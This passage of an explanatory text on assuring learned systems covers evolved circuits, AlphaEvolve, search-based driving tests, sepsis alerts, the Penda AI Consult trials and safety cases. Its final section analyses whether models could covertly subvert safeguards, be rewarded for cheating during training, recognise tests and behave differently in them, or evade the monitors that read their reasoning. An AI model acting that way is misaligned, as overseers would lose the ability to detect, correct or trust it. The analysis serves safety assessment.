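With k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> both set to 1, this rewards any circuit whose average output differs between the tones. A useless circuit that just copies its input to its output should score zero, because both tones are high half the time. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so copying circuits received a small score from this measurement error. Thompson's later corrections imply that the integrator's reading was about 0.7% higher for the copied 1 kHz tone than for the other.

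The small score was enough to trap the search, because copying is easy to evolve and the slight changes that might have led to a working circuit scored lower. Thompson measured the error and adjusted k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> so that copying scored zero. A copied tone looks nothing like a steady voltage on an oscilloscope, but a reviewer who saw only the scores could have mistaken the copying circuits for a first step towards telling the tones apart.

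More recent users have also struggled to express what they want as a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve, a newer evolutionary system, for mathematics. The experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints that would guide it towards valid solutions. They had to discover what they had left out of the problem, even though checking a mathematical object against its definition may be easy.

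### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses large language models to vary computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the system shows a language model an earlier program from a database, together with other programs and their scores. The model proposes a change to the code. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs the changed program and scores it, and the program goes into the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to mutation and calls the evaluator the fitness function.

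A language model can write a program that is plausible nonsense, but the evaluator should give such a program a low score. This safeguard is only as good as the evaluator, and it works only where a computer can do the scoring. Novikov and colleagues therefore leave out problems that need manual experiments.

One of their problems came from Google's data centres, where a program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory:

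score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg selects the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 10 processors and 10 GB free has c = 0.2 and m = 0.8, and scores −5.25. Borg therefore selects the first machine, which still has 2 processors and 8 GB free after taking the job. The second would have had 8 processors free but only 2 GB of memory.

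A reviewer can work out from the formula that the two fractions penalise lopsided use and that, among balanced machines, the rule prefers emptier ones. The reviewer might also notice that the published rule divides by zero if a job requests no memory, and ask whether Borg can ever receive such a job.

Google checked the rule in three ways. AlphaEvolve scored candidates in a simulator that used past workloads, engineers tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and after the rollout they measured its effect across all of Google's machines. According to Google's own figures, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources and had been in use for over a year at the time of the report (Google DeepMind, 2025).

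The rule's limited role probably matters as much as the tests. It only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine. This resembles the safety envelopes that surround an AI component with conventional logic, although the worst likely outcome here is inefficiency rather than injury.

Novikov and colleagues chose evolved code over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to rank the machines. They say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the performance comparison. The choice matters for assurance because a reviewer can examine this formula in minutes, even though a language model helped produce it. This advantage shrinks as programs grow, and AlphaEvolve can evolve programs hundreds of lines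 long.

The circuit change was to Google's Tensor Processing Units, its chips for machine learning. AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. The old circuit served as the specification, since the new one had to give the same output for every input. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, a computer could compare all 65,536 cases. Larger circuits need mathematical proof, as the neural networks for collision avoidance did. The change was modest but well checked. Novikov and colleagues mention "robust verification methods" without naming them, and report that the chip's designers confirmed the change was correct. Other design software, used later in the process, independently found the same improvement.

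Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing these chips. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes one circuit AlphaEvolve proposed as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. If even experts find a design counterintuitive, reading it provides little assurance, and the argument for trusting it depends almost entirely on the proof that it is equivalent to the old design.

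### Evolving the tests

An evolutionary search can also use danger as its fitness measure, to find situations in which a system fails. This is useful when features work well individually but may conflict when combined, as the rules in Uber's car did at Tempe.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of SafeDrive, four driving features from the supplier IEE. One follows the car in front, one obeys traffic signs, one brakes for pedestrians and one brakes for other obstacles. When their commands conflict, an integration component selects which to follow. For instance, it might let the command to keep up with the car in front override the command to brake for a pedestrian. IEE's engineers had written two versions of the component's rules.

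Each test was a list of numbers that set up a scene in a driving simulator: the positions and speeds of SafeDrive's car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a road sign, and one of ten levels of fog. The search created new tests by combining and altering old ones. It was "many-objective" in that it had a separate objective for every pairing of a branch in the integration rules with one of five safety requirements, such as not hitting a pedestrian. The search kept a test that came close to meeting one objective even if the test did badly on the others.

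For each objective, the search tried to reduce a score from 3 to 0:

| Score | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | The branch did not run |
| Above 1, up to 2 | The branch ran, but the component did not replace the relevant feature's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The component did so, but the car still met the safety requirement |
| 0 | The car broke the requirement |

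Within each band, the score measures how close the test came to the next band. A distance of x becomes x/(x + 1), so if the component weakens the braking and the car passes 3 metres from the pedestrian, the test scores 0.75. If the car passes at 1 metre, the test scores 0.5. The search keeps the test with the closer miss and varies it further.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones. One rewarded only running every branch, a common goal in software testing. The other also rewarded coming close to a safety violation, but ignored whether the component had overridden a feature. They ran each search 20 times on each version of SafeDrive. Each run lasted 12 hours, and together the runs took 60 days of computing. A failure counted as a feature interaction only if the responsible feature passed the same test on its own. The table shows the average number of such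 failures per run.

| What the score rewarded | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Running every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Running every branch and approaching a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every run of all three searches executed every branch, so a report of "100% branch coverage" would have sounded complete even though most of the known failures remained undetected.

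The team showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers had not known about any of them, agreed that all four came from interactions, and identified ways to change the rules. This is good evidence that the method finds real design faults, although it rests on only four cases, all in simulation. The experiment compared scores rather than search algorithms, so it shows that looking for unsafe overriding is useful, but not how much evolution improves on random testing with the same score.

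*Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020), by the same group, describes a way to correct such faults automatically. Engineers would still need to rerun the search after any repair, because a new priority between two features can create a conflict with a third.

### Tests written by language models

Random changes to a list of numbers can produce many dull or impossible scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a language model to write the scenarios instead. Given the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, the model proposes a scenario, such as a layout of obstacles. Another language model criticises the scenario so that it can be improved. A simulator then runs it and measures how well the system handles it.

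If the result looks like an edge case, a rare situation at the limits of the operating conditions, the model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes different ones. Software then groups the results to identify what triggered each weakness. Every scenario can be traced back to a requirement, which makes the scenarios easier to use in a safety case. The process runs on a laptop, so a company does not have to send its designs elsewhere.

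Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the baselines they tried. They criticise evolutionary methods for relying on random mutation and needing a lot of configuration. But their own cycle is close to AlphaEvolve's, with a language model generating the variations and a simulator scoring them.

A language model's general knowledge can help it suggest hazards that no engineer listed, such as a glass door or a wet floor. That knowledge may also bias the tests towards dangers that people often write about. The model that criticises the scenarios may have the same bias, even if it runs separately. Random mutation has no such knowledge, but it can produce combinations of numerical values that neither an engineer nor a language model would propose.

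### When a search finds nothing

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues never met all their objectives. Some may have been impossible, because not every requirement can be broken in every branch, and the search may have failed to reach others in time. They point out that nobody can know in advance which objectives are impossible. The number of failures found levelled off after about ten hours, which shows only that this search had stopped finding new ones.

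How much an empty search is worth depends on how often the search finds faults that exist. On the first version of SafeDrive, the branch-coverage search averaged 0.4 failures over 20 runs, or about eight in total, so more than half of the runs found none. Suppose an engineer gives even odds that a system has such faults, and the search detects them half the time. After an empty search, the probability of a fault is still:

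(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = one in three

With a search that detects them 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about one in 21.

A search that finds no failures also does not provide a failure rate. The calculation for failure-free miles does not apply, because a search deliberately picks unusual scenarios instead of meeting them as often as a driver would. Finding seven failures does not provide a rate either, since a driver could meet those situations every week or almost never.

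The search can find only failures that its simulator can produce and its scores can detect. SafeDrive's tests had one pedestrian and one car ahead, so they could not reveal a fault that needs two pedestrians. A stop-sign violation counted only if the car never slowed below 5 km/h, and a speeding violation only if the car exceeded the limit by at least 10 km/h. Experts chose these thresholds because anything beyond them is certainly a violation, but a car that rolls past a stop sign at 4 km/h passes the test.

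Engineers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting known ones in a copy of the system and counting how many it finds. If a search finds 19 of 20 planted faults and no others, that is much better evidence that the system has few real faults than knowing only that the search ran for 12 hours. However, people plant only the kinds of faults they can imagine, and the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

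## A sepsis score and a language model in clinics

A medical alert, like a cockpit advisory, prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Clinicians soon learn how often an alert is right, which depends on both the software and how common the illness is. Outsiders have now tested two such tools. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan clinics, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for possible mistakes.

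### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning as soon as possible. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis score that hundreds of hospitals installed. The score is calculated by logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, which multiplies items in a patient's record by fixed weights and adds them up. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

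Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the main results:

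- Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged: 33%.
- Specificity, the share of other stays that it correctly left unflagged: 83%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis: 12%.
- Area under the curve: 0.63. This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

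A specificity of 83% may sound respectable, but sepsis is uncommon enough to make most of the alerts false. In 1,000 hospital stays, the percentages work out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model flags 18% of all stays, and only 23 of the 181 flags are correct. That is about 13%, which differs from the published 12% because of rounding. In symbols, where p is the share of stays with sepsis:

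positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the number of false flags would have to fall from 158 to 23, which requires a specificity of 97.5%. The hospital could instead lower the alert threshold, which would catch more of the 47 missed cases but also flag more people without sepsis.

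Clinicians would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected the paper's original figure of 15.

Flagging a patient whom doctors are already treating adds little, so the model could have helped most by flagging patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Healthcare Innovation reports that it flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

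Epic had reported much better results, partly because it counted sepsis cases differently. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Billing codes also do not record when sepsis began, so they cannot show whether a warning came early enough to be useful.

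The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion and appear to have predicted the diagnosis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

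### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis score in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

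| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A vendor that advertised only the area under the curve would hide this from a buyer.

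The thresholds also differ widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alerts would have missed many of the patients who scored between 14 and 36. Each hospital therefore has to measure the model's performance on its own patients. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing this.

The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count. The researchers left them out because the model is unreliable in that hour without a blood count. These patients were 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

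Hospitals could silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which would reduce interruptions but not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

### TREWS and the clinicians who responded quickly

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors to develop another learned warning system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System). At one hospital it replaced a rule-based alert, which *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes as a pop-up for any patient who met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

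In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS at five hospitals, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%, which implies adjusted death rates of about 14% for the first group and 18% for the second.

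This shows that prompt responses were associated with higher survival in routine care, which the Michigan study could not examine. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond promptly or late, so the prompt responses may not have caused the difference in survival.

For example, suppose that the alert has no effect at all. On a quiet ward, 10% of patients with sepsis die and clinicians confirm 80 of 100 alerts promptly. On an overstretched ward, 25% die and clinicians confirm 40 of 100 promptly. The death rates are then:

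- Prompt response: (80 × 10% + 40 × 25%) ÷ 120 = 15%
- Late response: (20 × 10% + 60 × 25%) ÷ 80 = 21%

A useless alert appears to save six patients in every hundred. Adjusting for the ward would remove this error, but researchers can adjust only for what someone recorded. The comparison could also underestimate an alert's benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

The comparison also covers only what happens after a TREWS alert. It includes no patients treated without the system, so a hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS can't learn from it what would happen without any alerts.

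A randomised trial can answer that, but few researchers have run one. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured results in real care, including the TREWS study. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand. When staff had a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with standard care. The trial is better evidence that an alert changes what clinicians do, although it comes from one hospital and a different system.

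### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treat almost every kind of complaint. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built written decision trees for common conditions into its record software. Adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, while other improvements were also under way. But the trees covered only a few conditions, so Penda turned to a language model for the rest.

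AI Consult sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, along with Kenyan guidelines and examples of good answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion, but the clinician makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice that the clinician may open, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

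Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda had to change the tool and the clinics' working habits before the advice was of much use:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians had to ask for advice by clicking a button, and did so in about 60% of visits | The check runs by itself |
| When the check ran as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan | It runs whenever the clinician leaves an important field in the record |
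| Closing one red warning set off a check of unfinished notes, which led to another warning | Closing a warning no longer starts a check |
| Too many warnings concerned gaps in the patient's history | Penda relaxed the threshold, but kept red for missing vital signs |
| Clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way | A green tick appears when there is none |
| With many clinicians online, answers came too slowly | Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds |
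| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone for medicine | Penda coached them to write during the visit |

Penda learned that the answers were slow only by watching clinicians at work. Like the queue for Waymo's remote agents, the delay depended on how many people needed an answer at once, so tests with a few users had not revealed it.

### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the share of visits with an error after the first month. The first two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

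| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as it would have issued them to clinicians without it. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool, and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Faster answers probably contributed to the fall too.

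The error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Pairs of doctors had an agreement score of 0.22 on whether a visit contained a treatment error, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement should affect both groups equally, so it probably didn't cause the difference between them. But the ratings are too unreliable to conclude that 57% of Penda's patients received bad treatment.

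The raters also saw only the notes. A clinician who asks about a cough but does not write down the answer appears to have made an error, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more down. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the records rather than the care, especially for history-taking. But the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the group with the tool.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients for this follow-up. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

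OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for the company, and most of the rest worked for Penda. Blind rating and random assignment limit how much such interests can influence a result, but the study still needed to be repeated independently.

### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began at Penda on 22 April 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients, whom researchers telephoned after three days and again after 14.

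The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Independent family doctors judged each case. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly between clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group.

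The trial therefore did not find a benefit, but it does not rule out a small one. The researchers had planned for a tool that would halve treatment failures, and the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The control group may also have improved. The earlier study had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering red warnings, and any of them who were in the new trial's control group would have brought that habit with them.

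Experts again judged the notes to be better when clinicians had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings, and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought their decision justified in 28%. A better language model would make little difference when clinicians ignore its warnings. The trial had no extra incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study found larger effects after coaching.

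Some clinicians did act on them. Michigan Public (2026) describes one who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Such a case could justify the tool's cost of four US cents a patient, but it would barely affect an average over thousands of visits for coughs and fevers.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients. By the calculation used for failure-free miles, this shows with 95% confidence only that such harm occurs in fewer than about one visit in 1,560. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that limit would still allow up to about 255 cases. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences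 in hospital admissions and deaths.

### What the American regulator examines

The FDA regulates software if it counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record;
3. give recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision;
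4. let that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Lawyers and consultants disagree about what it changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of urgent decisions and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It concludes that more software will escape regulation. But Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the FDA's examples still treat urgent uses as devices. A summary by CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists sepsis alerts among those examples, so Hardian Health's reading is the safer one for a product like Epic's.

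It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers AI Consult. The tool gives a professional a written reason with its advice, as the exemption requires, but a language model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached the advice. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit, so the trial went ahead with approval from ethics and research bodies but no device review.

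If software counts as a medical device, its maker usually has to show before sale that it is equivalent to a product already on the market or, if there is none, that it is reasonably safe and effective for its stated use. The evidence for a predictive score is largely its accuracy on patients whose data were not used to develop it. For some products that read scans, makers also compare doctors' performance with and without the software, which tests doctors and software together. But the FDA does not approve each hospital's alert threshold, staffing or training.

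### Plans for changing the model

A learned model may need retraining as patients and treatments change, and a new FDA review each time would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on safety. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

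A plan for a sepsis score might allow retraining every year on a hospital's own records. The maker could install the new version only if it flagged at least 60% of sepsis cases among patients from the latest six months, and at least one in five of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Under these invented criteria, the second Epic model would have passed in Oregon, at Emory and at MetroHealth, but failed at Michigan. Changing the score to predict heart failure instead of sepsis would need a new application, because it would change the product's purpose.

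Such a plan suits a language model less well. Penda designed AI Consult to allow any other model to replace GPT-4o, and a replacement could change the advice in ways that no list of intended changes would cover. The maker could rerun a fixed set of test cases, but Agweyu and colleagues regard even their own trial as a benchmark for one model at one time. A plan for the model also wouldn't cover the coaching at Penda, which may have influenced the results more than any change to the software.

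The FDA has no separate route for generative devices and applies the same tests of intended use and risk to them as to other devices. Its digital health advisers devoted their first meeting, in November 2024, to how the agency should evaluate generative devices before and after sale. The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support does not specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Using the same tests treats products with the same use alike, but leaves makers to work out what evidence is enough for a model that can give different advice on the same notes.

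### Separate duties for maker and hospital in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two mandatory safety standards for health software, in addition to the rules for medical devices. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires the maker to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the software to assess the risks in its own setting.

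The maker's safety case report connects the two. Under DCB0129, it lists the hazards, the controls built into the product and any controls the maker has transferred to the user. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) advises NHS organisations that they have a right to see this report and should use it to make sure they put the transferred controls into practice.

If an English clinic installed a tool like AI Consult, three of the problems from this section might be divided up like this:

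| Hazard | Maker's duty under DCB0129 | Clinic's duty under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice arrives after the patient has left | Return answers within three seconds at full load; tell the clinic that staff must write notes during the visit | Check that staff do so, and measure the delay on its own network |
| Clinicians dismiss correct warnings | Limit false warnings and report how often they occur | Track unresolved warnings and coach staff |
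| The tool recommends a test that the clinic does not offer | Let the clinic list its tests | Keep the list up to date |

Of these rules, only DCB0160 always requires someone to examine the clinician and the tool together where they will work. It does not require a trial, so a clinic could comply with a careful risk assessment that never measures whether clinicians make fewer errors with the tool. Such an assessment might miss the problem seen in Penda's first month, when the advice was generally good but clinicians often did not act on it.

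Khozam, a pharmacist at an NHS hospital trust, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that both standards assume software with fixed logic that will behave in use as it did in tests. This criticism is fair when nobody revisits the safety case. The division of duties would still make sense for a language model if the maker had to report every change of model and the hospital had to repeat its checks after each one.

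A more immediate problem is that many hospitals do not follow the standards. A study published in August 2026 found that NHS organisations in England were "systematically failing to comply", according to BMJ Group (2026). The study recommends that a central body assess products while hospitals manage local risks, with more professional safety officers and a regulator able to enforce the rules. Central assessment would spare hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same work on the same software, but they would still need to check a score like Epic's locally, because one hospital needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because of AI, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

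## Safety cases for general-purpose models and agents

OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, as a general-purpose model rather than for Kenyan clinics. Other companies turn it into products, and the public uses it for whatever they like. Some of these products are agents, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. A safety case depends on a given use and environment, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

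### Hazards without a list of uses

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how engineers assure a system such as an autopilot. The engineers describe its environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it, and verify it against the requirements. Finally, they assemble the safety case.

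Specification and verification are difficult for any learned component. With a general-purpose model, the steps before them are difficult too, because the developer doesn't know where the model will be used. The companies that build applications with it have to carry out those steps instead.

Aviation's record suggests that gaps in requirements are dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby trace software-related accidents in modern aircraft to requirements that did not deal with a hazard, such as the failure of a single sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify software against its requirements.

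*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about developers' concern that a model could help a non-expert create a biological threat. The model cannot cause this harm on its own, because someone must also have hostile intent and the resources to act on it. That is correct, but the developer of a model with millions of users can reasonably assume that such a person exists.

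*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more difficulties. Developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. The supplier may also update the model without the consent of the companies that build on it, so a product's safety case may cover a different version from the one in use.

Much of the recent literature is about what developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should show. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) explicitly excludes companies that build products on these models, but a complete argument needs both the developers and these companies.

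### Three kinds of argument

Developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards make the capability acceptable, or that the model behaves as intended.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Failed attempts at the necessary tasks, and reasons to think the testers got the best out of the model | A new model, or new tools for the old one, can do it |
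| Safeguards suffice | Attempts by skilled people to defeat the safeguards, and monitoring in use | Someone finds a way around them |
| The model behaves as intended | Records of its training, tests of its behaviour, and logs of its use | It behaves differently in a situation nobody tested |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) links the first two. A model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Below High, the developer can rely on what the model cannot do. At High, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, and at Critical it also requires them during development.

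Establishing that a model cannot do a task is difficult. If a model fails in all 50 attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 6%. But at a rate of 6%, a user who made another 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed tests provide little reassurance if the user can recognise a correct answer.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists 16 arguments that developers could use as building blocks for a safety case. It rates each argument by how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three. The highest-ranked are monitoring, reasoning that the model writes out for people to read, and testbeds for trying out safety methods.

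### One argument, premise by premise

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims. With a conclusion added, they form a safety argument:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert safeguards.
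2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.
5. Therefore, the risk that the model will covertly subvert safeguards in internal use is acceptable.

To check premise 1, assessors need the training data and the scoring rules. A badly designed training exercise can reward a model for cheating. Reviewers can remove the flawed exercises they find, but they may miss some. They could estimate how many they miss by planting flawed exercises, as engineers plant faults to measure how many a search finds.

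Premise 2 assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests. If the tests are representative, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. But if the model recognised that it was being tested in 900 of them, only the other 100 may be good evidence, and the upper bound rises to 3%. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

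Premise 3 relies on premise 4, because a log contains only detected attempts. Suppose monitors record no attempts in 100,000 internal tasks. If they detect every attempt, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. If they detect only one in ten, the rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

The argument therefore depends most on premise 4, which requires that the model write out its reasoning and that this reasoning reflect what the model does. There was the same doubt about whether the reasons AI Consult gave clinicians reflected what it did. OpenAI's guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training. This should reduce the risk that the model learns to write reasoning that earns a high grade instead of explaining its actions.

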